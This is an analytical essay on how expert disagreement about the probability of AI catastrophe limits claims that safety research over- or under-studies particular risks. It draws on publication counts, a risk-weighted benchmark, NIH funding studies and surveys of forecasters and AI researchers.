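# How expert disagreement about AI catastrophe limits judgements that safety research is skewed

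## How a risk-weighted benchmark for safety research works

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People may use AI to build weapons or break into computer networks, and developers may lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Broader definitions of the field also include the risk that ordinary products discriminate against people, mislead them or make them dependent. Researchers and money are scarce, so work on one danger leaves less for the others. Several recent papers claim that the field studies some risks too much and neglects others.

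Claims that safety research is skewed usually rest on counts of publications. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on safety. Three topics accounted for 72% of these: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered the topics closest to the catastrophes the field warns about, which are control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk. Only about one in nine safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups.

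Other authors find the gap elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for work on threats to cognition and mental health. They found 10 papers among roughly 18,000 in 2025, none of them about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to machines. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a shortage of research on AI systems after their release, especially from companies. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the field already addresses a wide range of risks and that its reputation for focusing mainly on human extinction does not match its published work.

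Calling safety research skewed requires a standard for how much work each risk should get, and a count of papers alone does not provide one. Twenty-eight papers are few compared with 2,182, but whether they are too few depends on how likely the catastrophes are, how bad they would be and how much another paper would help. Chalkidis and Søgaard support their case with studies of people who rely too heavily on chatbots, but they do not weigh that harm against the harm from, say, AI-assisted bioweapons. Silva compares safety research with ethics research and with the field's own public warnings, but neither comparison establishes how much effort a given risk deserves.

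### Effort in proportion to expected harm

An obvious benchmark for safety research is the amount of harm it could prevent. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that the field should rank research directions solely by how well they reduce harm, and that it will probably reduce less harm if it confines itself to catastrophes or to engineering methods. Risk managers have a more quantitative rule, which is to rank risks by their impact weighted by likelihood, then allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributes this rule to ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. ISO, which publishes the standard, describes it more loosely as helping organisations that want to "effectively allocate and use resources for risk treatment".

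Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths therefore has the same expected harm as a certainty of ten thousand deaths. In AI safety, a risk-weighted benchmark is the share of research effort each risk would receive if effort were proportional to expert estimates of expected harm. Under this benchmark, two risks with the same estimated expected harm would receive equal shares.

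A risk-weighted benchmark relies on experts because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks among the things that still lack methods of measurement. The remaining option is expert elicitation, which means collecting numerical judgements from selected people where data are lacking.

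Many of these judgements concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's overall catastrophe probability, often called P(doom), is the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe of a stated kind by a stated date. A scenario weight is the probability they give to one route to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, if an AI catastrophe happens. Someone with an overall probability of 10% and a weight of 30% on engineered pandemics therefore gives a 3% probability to an AI catastrophe by that route. People's estimates of these numbers differ so much that it is easier to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

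### The precedent in medical research

Since the 1990s, health researchers have made this kind of comparison for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. A similar complaint prompted their work. A 1998 National Academies report describes patient advocates telling Congress that the NIH neglected their disease relative to others.

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared NIH spending on individual diseases in 1996 with six measures of disease burden. Spending had no relation to the number of new cases, existing cases or days in hospital. It correlated weakly with deaths (0.40) and more strongly with disability-adjusted life-years (0.62), each of which represents the loss of one year of healthy life. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia looked generously funded by every measure, but for some other diseases the result depended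 on the measure used.

*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the exercise for 29 conditions with spending from 2006. DALYs explained 33% of the variation in funding, down from 39% ten years earlier. In the main model, perinatal conditions (those arising around birth) received $297 million more than expected. In another model, which assumed no funding for a disease with no burden and also accounted for hospital stays and charges, they received $194 million less than expected. Asthma moved from a shortfall of $198 million to an excess of $40 million. AIDS received far more than expected and depression far less in every model. So even where statisticians can measure burden from death certificates and epidemiological studies, changing the model can reverse some of the less extreme results.

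Gillum and colleagues calculated expected funding by fitting a line through actual funding, so a disease counts as underfunded when it gets less than the NIH usually gives to diseases with that burden. On that line, a doubling of DALYs went with only 37% more funding, whereas proportional funding would also double. If a funder underfunds all high-burden diseases alike, the fitted line falls too, so the comparison does not reveal the error. A risk-weighted benchmark avoids this problem because it does not depend on present spending, but its shape has to come from an argument about how research reduces harm.

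Researchers also disagree on how closely funding must match disease burden to be good enough. Gillum and colleagues called the fit they found modest and concluded that attempts at reform had not worked well. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* found almost the same fit for 2017, with DALYs explaining 31% of the variation in funding, but interpreted it as a sign of proportionate allocation. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* found that most of the 46 diseases it covered received close to their expected funding. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, found almost no correlation across 27 diseases and wrote of long-standing inefficiency.

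### Deriving the benchmark

It isn't obvious that effort should be proportional to expected harm. If every additional researcher did as much good as the one before, the best plan would be to put everyone on the risk where each does the most good. Spreading effort makes sense because returns diminish, and the best split depends on how quickly they diminish.

For each risk, let *p* be its probability, *L* the loss it would cause, *x* the research effort it receives and *t* its tractability, meaning how much the risk falls for each additional unit of effort. Because that amount shrinks as effort increases, *t* enters the formula as a constant that scales the whole curve, and one compares the tractability of two risks at the same level of effort.

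Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of effort removes the same further slice of a risk. The harm that all the research together averts is then

*p*₁*L*₁*t*₁ ln *x*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂*t*₂ ln *x*₂ + …

and the aim is to make this sum as large as possible with a fixed total of effort. At the best split nobody can gain by moving a researcher from one risk to another, which means that the last unit of effort averts the same harm everywhere. For any one risk, that last unit averts *pLt*/*x*. Setting this equal across all risks gives

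*x* ∝ *pLt*

so a risk's benchmark share is its own *pLt* divided by the sum of *pLt* over all the risks. If the risks are equally tractable, *t* drops out and what is left is the rule that Saeri and colleagues attribute to ISO 31000. That rule therefore rests on two assumptions, logarithmic returns and equal tractability. (The expression *pLt*/*x* is also close to the "three factor" model that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours have used to choose among causes, a parallel that *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* draws: *pL* is the scale of a problem, *t* its tractability and 1/*x* its neglectedness.)

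The theoretical case used here for logarithmic returns comes from an essay by Cotton-Barratt for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He models a field as a stock of separate problems whose difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and whose benefits have no strong relation to their difficulty. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold step up in difficulty contains about as many problems as the step below, and so about as much benefit, but takes ten times as much effort to complete. Benefit therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and he excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest. The warning about beginnings seems relevant to AI safety because research on catastrophic topics looks like a field just starting,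 at least at academic conferences. Silva found 28 such papers, of which 14 dealt with scheming and deception, 11 with dangerous-capability evaluations, two with control and one with biorisk.

The usual alternative is a power law, in which the harm averted grows as *x* to the power *a*, with *a* between 0 and 1. The last unit of effort on a risk now averts *a* × *pLt* × *x*^(*a*−1). Setting that equal across risks gives

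*x* ∝ (*pLt*)^(1/(1−*a*))

Lichtenberg (2001), in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*, derived the same result for disease, with the number of patients replacing *pL* and a term for research productivity replacing *t*. In his model, a disease twice as common as another should receive more than twice the money. He had to treat productivity as unobservable, and anyone applying the formula to AI has the same problem with *t*. He also noted that if research has been least productive on the most burdensome diseases, even a well-run funder will appear to respond too weakly to burden.

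The exponent 1/(1−*a*) magnifies disagreement. At *a* = 0.5 it equals 2, so two experts who differ tenfold on the *pLt* of a risk differ a hundredfold on how much effort it should get relative to the others. A panel's spread is often given as an interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentile answers, and at *a* = 0.5 this distance doubles on a logarithmic scale, which counts factors of ten. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default but modelled GiveWell's returns with a curve equivalent to *a* = 0.625. At that value a tenfold disagreement grows to more than 460-fold.

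Both versions of the formula add up the harm averted risk by risk, but the effects of some kinds of work depend on each other. A test that detects a dangerous capability prevents little harm if nobody has built safeguards to apply afterwards, and safeguards do little if nobody knows when to apply them. *When causes multiply* shows that funding for causes whose effects multiply should follow their output elasticities, meaning how strongly the joint result responds to a percentage increase in each. The benchmark is therefore better suited to dividing effort among separate risks than among tools that researchers use together against one risk.

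### The skew ratio

A risk's skew ratio is its actual share of research effort divided by its benchmark share. By that benchmark, a risk is over-studied if its ratio is above 1 and under-studied if it is below 1. For example, a field might have only two risks, A and B, with B receiving 5% of the effort, and an expert might put the *pLt* of A at ten times that of B. The table shows the results for B under the three curves.

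| Returns to effort | Benchmark share of B | Skew ratio of B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 9.1% | 0.55 |
| Power law, *a* = 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| Power law, *a* = 0.625 | 0.2% | 23 |

B goes from neglected to heavily over-studied even though the expert's views and the number of papers have not changed. A colleague who gives the two risks equal *pLt* would put B's benchmark share at 50% and its skew ratio at 0.1 under every curve. With logarithmic returns, the expert and her colleague agree that B is neglected and differ only on how badly, but under either power law they disagree about the direction of the skew.

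The actual share, the numerator of the skew ratio, is hard to measure. Interpretability and red-teaming are methods, and an interpretability paper may be meant to detect deception, find bias or satisfy curiosity about a model. Somebody has to assign such papers to risks before computing the ratio. The NIH studies had the same problem. Gillum and colleagues note that basic science accounts for about 55% of the agency's spending and that much of it is hard to credit to any one disease. The share also depends on how safety is defined. Silva chose a narrow definition, modelled on the frameworks that AI companies publish, and acknowledges that another classification of overlapping conferences counts robustness and explainability as safety too. A wider definition increases the total and reduces the share of every topic already included.

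### When the overall probability of catastrophe cancels

Experts disagree most visibly about P(doom), but this disagreement makes no difference to some benchmark comparisons.

Consider one person dividing effort among several routes to the same catastrophe. Call her overall catastrophe probability *P* and her weight on a given route *w*. The probability of that route is *P* × *w*, and its benchmark share under logarithmic returns is

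*PwLt* / (sum of *PwLt* over all routes) = *wt* / (sum of *wt* over all routes)

*P* appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. *L* also cancels, because all the routes end in the same loss. Only scenario weights and tractability are left. Suppose one person puts the overall probability at 1% and another at 50%, but both give a weight of 60% to loss of control and 40% to engineered pandemics, with equal tractability. Both arrive at a benchmark of 60 to 40, or 69 to 31 under a power law with *a* = 0.5. If the routes differ in severity, with one ending in extinction and another in a collapse humanity could recover from, *L* stays in the formula, but *P* still cancels.

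The cancellation is exact only if harms simply add. At high probabilities they do not quite, because research that closes off one route does no good if another kills everyone anyway. The correction is small. If someone assigns probabilities of 30% and 20% to two independent routes, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point is worth about 14% more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. At 0.3% and 0.2%, the difference is about 0.1%.

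The value of *P* does affect a comparison between catastrophe research and research on present harms, because present harms such as discrimination are already happening and their expected harm does not contain *P*. Suppose a present harm causes a loss *H* with certainty, a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* a hundred times as large, and research on both has equal tractability and logarithmic returns. At *P* = 1% the benchmark splits effort evenly between them. At *P* = 10% catastrophe research should get 91%, and at *P* = 0.1% it should get 9%. With *a* = 0.5 those two figures become 99% and 1%. People can also dispute the ratio of *L* to *H*, because someone who counts the loss of all future generations will put *L* enormously higher than someone who counts only people now alive.

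Only some published claims of skew depend on P(doom). People with very different values of P(doom) could together assess the complaint that biorisk or scheming gets too little attention compared with other routes to catastrophe, provided they agree on scenario weights and tractability. Chalkidis and Søgaard contrast deskilling and addiction with research on malicious use, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that comparison depends on how probable the catastrophic outcomes are. So does any verdict on the balance between the 2,182 safety papers and the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva's count.

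### The choices a benchmark requires

Anyone computing a benchmark has to decide whose estimates to use, as well as choosing a curve for returns and a figure for tractability. The candidates include AI researchers, specialists in catastrophic risk and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in tournaments on short-term questions. Someone also has to decide which scenarios to list, because an unlisted risk gets no weight and dividing one route into two may change the total that respondents give it.

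The benchmark also needs a fixed question, because extinction by 2100 and a million deaths by 2030 are different events and ought to get different answers. Even when the event is the same, the way a question is worded can change people's answers, which is called a framing effect. Finally, several people's probabilities have to be combined into one, which is called pooling. Common methods are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. When answers span several orders of magnitude, a few very high ones can dominate the mean while hardly moving the median.

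## How widely estimates of AI catastrophe differ within one group of experts

People who publish a P(doom) have often answered slightly different questions in different years, so a gap between two published figures may not reflect any disagreement about AI. A 2022 forecasting tournament and a December 2024 poll of AI researchers avoid this problem by asking everyone in a group the same question. In both, people with similar backgrounds still gave very different probabilities, though the size of the differences depends heavily on how spread is measured.

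### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some superforecasters and others specialists in one of the risks. The organisers gave them background material, including earlier expert estimates where these existed, and asked them to write out their reasons. Participants then discussed the questions for four months, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much.

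Nobody can reward a forecaster for being right about human extinction, so the organisers instead paid for persuasive arguments and used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers. They also asked questions that would resolve within a few years, so that they could check accuracy directly. Participants therefore gave their long-run answers after reading the material and hearing objections.

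Eighty-eight superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, and the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Since no probability can exceed 1, at least one forecaster must have answered roughly one in 100 billion or less, and others answered zero.

The 29 AI experts who answered the same question had a median of 3%. Two gave answers far below the rest. The other 27 ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty and were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is also how the political writer Richard Hanania read the tournament's chart. An even spread means that about as many experts fall between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%. The midpoint of this scale is 3.2%, close to the experts' median. If the spread were perfectly even, the middle half of the answers would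 run from about 0.6% to 18%, an interquartile range of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Estimates differed more for earlier dates. The AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, and their estimates for 2050 were more scattered than those for 2100. The superforecasters' interquartile ranges were also generally larger for 2030 than for 2100, most clearly on AI.

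Disagreement about the speed of AI progress could explain part of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a different panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a factor of about 12. For 2100 the figures were 2% and 10%, a factor of five. Two people who agree about everything except the speed of progress would therefore differ by a larger factor for 2030 than for 2100. Another cause is that no estimate can exceed 100%. Over eight years, a 5% annual risk adds up to 84 times as much as a 0.05% annual risk, but over 78 years only 26 times as much, because the higher total is by then close to 100%. This limit matters for the AI experts, some of whom gave estimates close to it, but hardly at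 all for superforecasters, whose median was below 1%.

Nuclear war is a useful comparison because it is an older and better documented danger. Superforecasters disagreed less about the risk of extinction from nuclear war or natural threats than from AI. Their estimates for nuclear war by 2100 clustered around one in a thousand, apart from one answer of one in a trillion. But specialists did not consistently agree more about their own subject. AI experts disagreed about AI roughly as much overall as superforecasters did, and nuclear experts disagreed slightly more about nuclear war than about AI. There were only 14 nuclear experts, so a few people could have produced that difference.

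The 15 experts on existential risk in general agreed most closely. Their estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 spanned one or two orders of magnitude, though they too disagreed widely about 2030. Their agreement may reflect who enters the field more than what its members know, since people who think extinction very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it. Even so, 59 people who gave estimates before attending a 2026 summit on existential risk differed by at least a factor of a hundred on the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%.

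### Percentage points, factors of ten and zeros

Two forecasters who put the chance of extinction at 0.0001% and 0.1% are about a tenth of a percentage point apart, but the second thinks extinction is a thousand times as likely as the first does. Two others who put it at 25% and 75% are 50 points apart but differ by a factor of three. Which pair disagrees more depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A chart with an ordinary percentage axis therefore makes the sceptical half of the superforecasters look tightly clustered near zero, even though some of them differ by many orders of magnitude.

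For a risk-weighted benchmark, the factor by which estimates differ is usually more relevant than the gap in percentage points, because under logarithmic returns a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in recommended effort relative to other risks. Percentage points are more natural for other decisions, such as whether a government should ban a technology. It might treat 0.0001% and 0.1% alike but respond very differently to 25% and 75%.

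Differences between estimates are hard to measure in factors of ten when some experts answer zero, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving those experts out makes the group look more united than it is, because they are its most sceptical members. Replacing each zero with a tiny number keeps them in, but the result may then depend on the number chosen.

A made-up group of 29 people, the same number as the tournament's AI experts, shows how much this matters. Two of them answer zero, and the other 27 give answers spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%. The table gives three measures of their spread in orders of magnitude. The standard deviation, which measures typical distance from the mean, is calculated here on the logarithms of the answers.

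| Treatment of the two zeros | Full range | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Replaced with one in a billion | 9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Replaced with one in a quadrillion | 15 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Two people out of 29 can quadruple the standard deviation while changing the interquartile range by no more than a tenth of an order of magnitude. The interquartile range is stable because it does not depend on how small the answers below the 25th percentile are. It stops working once more than a quarter of the group answers zero, because the 25th percentile is then zero. Something like this may have happened among members of the public in the tournament. Their standard deviation, which excluded zeros, was about the same for AI as for other threats, but their interquartile range, which included zeros, was much larger for AI.

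### The 2024 survey of AI researchers

The tournament's group of AI experts was small, and its members had agreed to months of debate about extinction. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much larger and more typical group of researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its fourth survey, after those in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that the organisers invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The survey ran in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026.

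One question asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Hanania gives the 25th and 75th percentiles as 1% and 25%. The median and 75th percentile agree with Portfolio's figures for three versions of the question combined, where 51% of 1,489 researchers answered at least 10% and 26% answered at least 25%.

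The middle half of the researchers' answers therefore spans 24 percentage points, from 1% to 25%, which is a factor of 25, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. That is close to the 1.5 estimated above for the tournament's AI experts, even though the two surveys had different participants and the later one covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The other half of the researchers gave answers outside this range, some as high as 100%. Within the range, the part from 1% to 10% covers a factor of ten and the part from 10% to 25% a factor of only 2.5, though the upper part is wider in percentage points (15 against nine).

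All three percentiles are round numbers, probably because people round their answers. Few people can tell whether their probability is 9% or 11%, so they write 10%, and the answers cluster at a few values. A percentile therefore tends to stay at one popular value until enough answers change, then jump to another. In the combined sample of 1,489, just over half answered at least 10%, and if about 15 of them had written 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. The upper quartile would have fallen if roughly the same number had answered 20% instead of 25%.

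The 2023 survey had such a jump. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three versions of the question about extinction or similar outcomes had a median of 5% and a fourth had 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share of researchers answering at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across wordings. A median of 10% requires at least half the researchers to answer 10% or more, so a difference of at most 13 percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. For the same reason, the rise in the median for the general question from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 does not show that a typical researcher became twice as worried.

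Rounding also hides disagreement among sceptics. Somebody who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter it as 0.0001%, and may well enter 0 or 1 instead. Some survey questions make such small numbers even harder to give by asking people to divide 100% among several outcomes. If the lowest estimates span a narrower range in a survey than in the tournament, rounding could be the reason.

Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop, a question that required no probabilities. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29% if it kept its current speed and 34% if it developed more slowly. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to receive more or much more support. About half of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, so many of those who want more safety research are probably in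 that less worried half. Those who want more safety research may also disagree about which risks it should address.

### Narrow confidence intervals around divided groups

With more than a thousand answers, a survey can produce a very precise mean, and readers may take the precision for agreement. The standard error of a mean, which measures how much it would vary from one random sample to another, is

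standard error = *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* the number of people. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. Because *n* is in the denominator, the interval keeps shrinking as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before.

The mean estimate in the combined 2024 sample was 18.2%. Researchers with that mean would be most divided if 18.2% of them were certain of catastrophe and the rest were certain it would not happen. The standard deviation would then be 38.6 percentage points. With 1,489 respondents, the standard error would be about one point, and the confidence interval would run from roughly 16% to 20%. No other set of 1,489 answers with this mean could produce a much wider interval, so the interval would be narrow whether or not researchers agreed.

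Grace and colleagues warn about this in discussing their forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task. The confidence interval around the forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which they attribute to the larger sample, not to respondents' predictions converging. The survey had 2,778 participants in total, up from 738. If the number answering a given question rose in the same proportion and the spread of answers stayed the same, the interval would shrink to about half its width.

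The opposite error is also possible. If 29 experts and 1,489 researchers had the same spread of opinion, the confidence interval for the experts would be about seven times as wide because there are fewer of them. Someone comparing the two intervals might wrongly conclude that the experts were more divided.

A confidence interval also covers only random sampling error. About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply. If their views differ from those of the people who did, a larger sample with the same response rate would not correct the mean. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

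The wide range of answers reflects experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts as well as disagreement between them. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two across a wide set of forecasts about AI and found that each accounted for about half of the total variation. The answers that Grace and colleagues collected about the long-term effects of AI show the same mixture. Of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

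### Whether a few tiny answers create the disagreement

The full 100-billion-fold range of estimates largely reflects a few people who favour very small numbers, and is weak evidence about experts in general. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is only 2.4 orders of magnitude below certainty, so at least eight and a half of the 11 orders of magnitude that their estimates span lie below the median. One person could have added most of that distance by entering more zeros after the decimal point.

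There is also little reason to think that people choose such tiny numbers carefully. Many people who answer "one in a trillion" probably just mean "no". Under the Brier score, a common way of marking forecasts, the penalty for an event that does not happen is the square of the probability the forecaster gave it. That is a trillionth of a point for an answer of one in a million and even less for one in a trillion, so she has practically no reason to prefer one to the other. Checking her record would not help either, since she would have to make about a million one-in-a-million forecasts before one could be expected to come true.

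Several superforecasters in the tournament gave very low answers, however. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for existential risk from AI, once put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. That estimate would not place him among the most sceptical tenth of the 88 superforecasters, so about nine or more of them were at least four orders of magnitude below their group's median. Removing a few outliers would not close the gap between these people and the rest.

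The middle half of the answers is a fairer basis for judging how much the disagreement matters, because it excludes the extremes. The table shows the share of effort that should go to catastrophe research rather than to work on present harms, at each of the three quartiles from the 2024 survey. The overall probability of catastrophe does not cancel out in this comparison. The table assumes logarithmic returns, equal tractability and a single present harm that is certain to occur, and it varies how much worse the catastrophe would be.

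| Loss from catastrophe relative to present harm | Probability 1% | Probability 10% | Probability 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 50% | 71% |
| 100 times | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 99% | 99.6% |

If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, researchers at the lower and upper quartiles disagree about whether catastrophe research should be a small part of the effort or most of it. If it is a thousand times as bad, they would all put nearly all the effort into catastrophe research. Some of the disagreement is hard to see in shares close to 100%, but the share left for present harms still falls from 9% at the lower quartile to 0.4% at the upper, a factor of more than 20. Under a power law with *a* = 0.5, the factor of 25 between the quartiles becomes a factor of 625 in the recommended ratio of effort.

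The tiny answers have no practical effect on most of these comparisons. If a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the present harm, catastrophe research gets 0.1% of the effort at a probability of one in a million, and even less at one in a trillion. The tiny answers matter a great deal to someone who counts the loss of all future generations and so rates the catastrophe as, say, 100 million times as bad as the present harm. Catastrophe research would then get 99% of the effort at one in a million and 0.01% at one in a trillion.

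## Whose estimates should count, and whether debate narrows the gap

A risk-weighted benchmark depends on whose estimates it uses, and the choice of group can matter as much as the disagreement within each group. The medians of four groups range from 0.38% to 25%, a factor of 66. Among the AI researchers who answered in 2024, the middle half of estimates spans a factor of 25. The table shows the share of effort that each median would give to catastrophe research rather than to work on a present harm. As before, it assumes logarithmic returns, equal tractability and a present harm that is certain to occur.

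| Group and date | Event | Median | Share if catastrophe is 10 times as bad | Share if 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 4% | 28% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 50% | 91% |
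| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 71% | 96% |

Part of this gap comes from differences between the questions. The researchers and the summit attendees estimated the risk of disempowerment as well as extinction, and the summit question did not mention AI. On another panel, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the same fraction applied to the summit's median, the risk from AI would be about 17%, still far above either figure from the tournament.

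The superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the same months, so wording cannot explain the difference between them. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. It was about 37 times as high for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 times as high for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). The public's medians, 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100, were close to the AI experts'.

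Superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about some AI disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. A benchmark for disasters of that size would therefore change little if it used superforecasters' estimates instead of experts'. Not all skilled forecasters give low estimates for the worst outcomes, either. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

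### Who gets asked and who answers

Nobody knows whether the low response rate and the shortage of authors from leading AI companies pushed the 2024 survey's estimates up or down. People alarmed by AI may be more eager to answer a survey about it, or they may be busier and less likely to answer. A small bias would be enough to move the median estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 45% of non-respondents would have put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% of respondents, the share across everyone invited would be about 46% and the median would fall below 10%.

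Some prominent sceptics decline to put a number on the risk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has refused to, though he has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, has said only that it is "pretty unlikely". The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that such forecasts are a mistake because no evidence supports them. Sceptics who stay out of a survey cannot lower its median. Suppose ten more sceptics had joined the tournament's 29 AI experts and all had answered below 0.1%. If the original answers were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as they appeared to be, the median would have dropped from 3% to roughly 0.6%.

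The summit has the opposite problem, since almost everyone who goes to a meeting about existential risk takes it seriously. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the Summit on Existential Security for people it regards as leaders in the field. The organisers surveyed attendees beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who agreed. Half the estimates were between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest estimate was 5%, which is higher than the median of the tournament's AI experts and 13 times the median of the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI researchers in 2024 answered 1% or less, so the published summit answers left out a view that is common among researchers.

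The results started an argument about whom the organisers had invited. One critic wrote that the guest list favoured a single cluster of people and institutions around effective altruism, which he estimated accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also objected that the organisers' reading list included memos by well-known people in that cluster urging more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and that the survey then found that attendees wanted more of that work. Another critic listed groups with their own views, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and doubted that the summit had invited their sharpest dissenters. An attendee thought that about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

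The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain beliefs, and that some people had read the memos before answering the survey. But he thought many had probably answered before reading them, although he did not have full data. He also said that attendees' votes soon decided which memos appeared prominently, and that he had run the survey partly because he already knew of disagreements over resources.

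The complaint about the memos applies mostly to the summit's questions on resources, since a memo about one kind of takeover need not change anyone's estimate of the total risk. The complaint about invitations applies directly to the 25% figure, and would apply even if every attendee had answered before reading the memos.

### A benchmark drawn from the field it is meant to judge

Critics who call safety research skewed often blame the researchers' training, their employers or the social circles that recruited them. If these researchers also supply the estimates for the benchmark, any bias they have will affect it too. Researchers tend to study the risks they consider most serious, and years of work on a risk may make it seem more serious still.

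Suppose that 90 of a field's 100 researchers study loss of control and ten study engineered pandemics. Each gives their own topic a scenario weight of 80% and the other topic 20%. The average weight on pandemics is then 26%, and since pandemics get 10% of the effort, their skew ratio is 0.38. If the field had recruited equal numbers of each kind of researcher, the average weight would have been 50%, and the same 10% of effort would give a ratio of 0.2. Using the field's own estimates therefore nearly doubles the ratio, which makes pandemics look less neglected. If everyone gave their own topic a weight of 100%, the average weights would match the actual division of effort, and no topic could look neglected.

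In this example the bias pushes every skew ratio towards 1, so researchers who say their own field neglects a risk are more convincing than those who say the balance is about right. This rule can fail when a neglected topic becomes fashionable. The critic of the summit's reading list in effect described such a case, in which influential people call for more work on a topic and their colleagues agree before much of that work exists.

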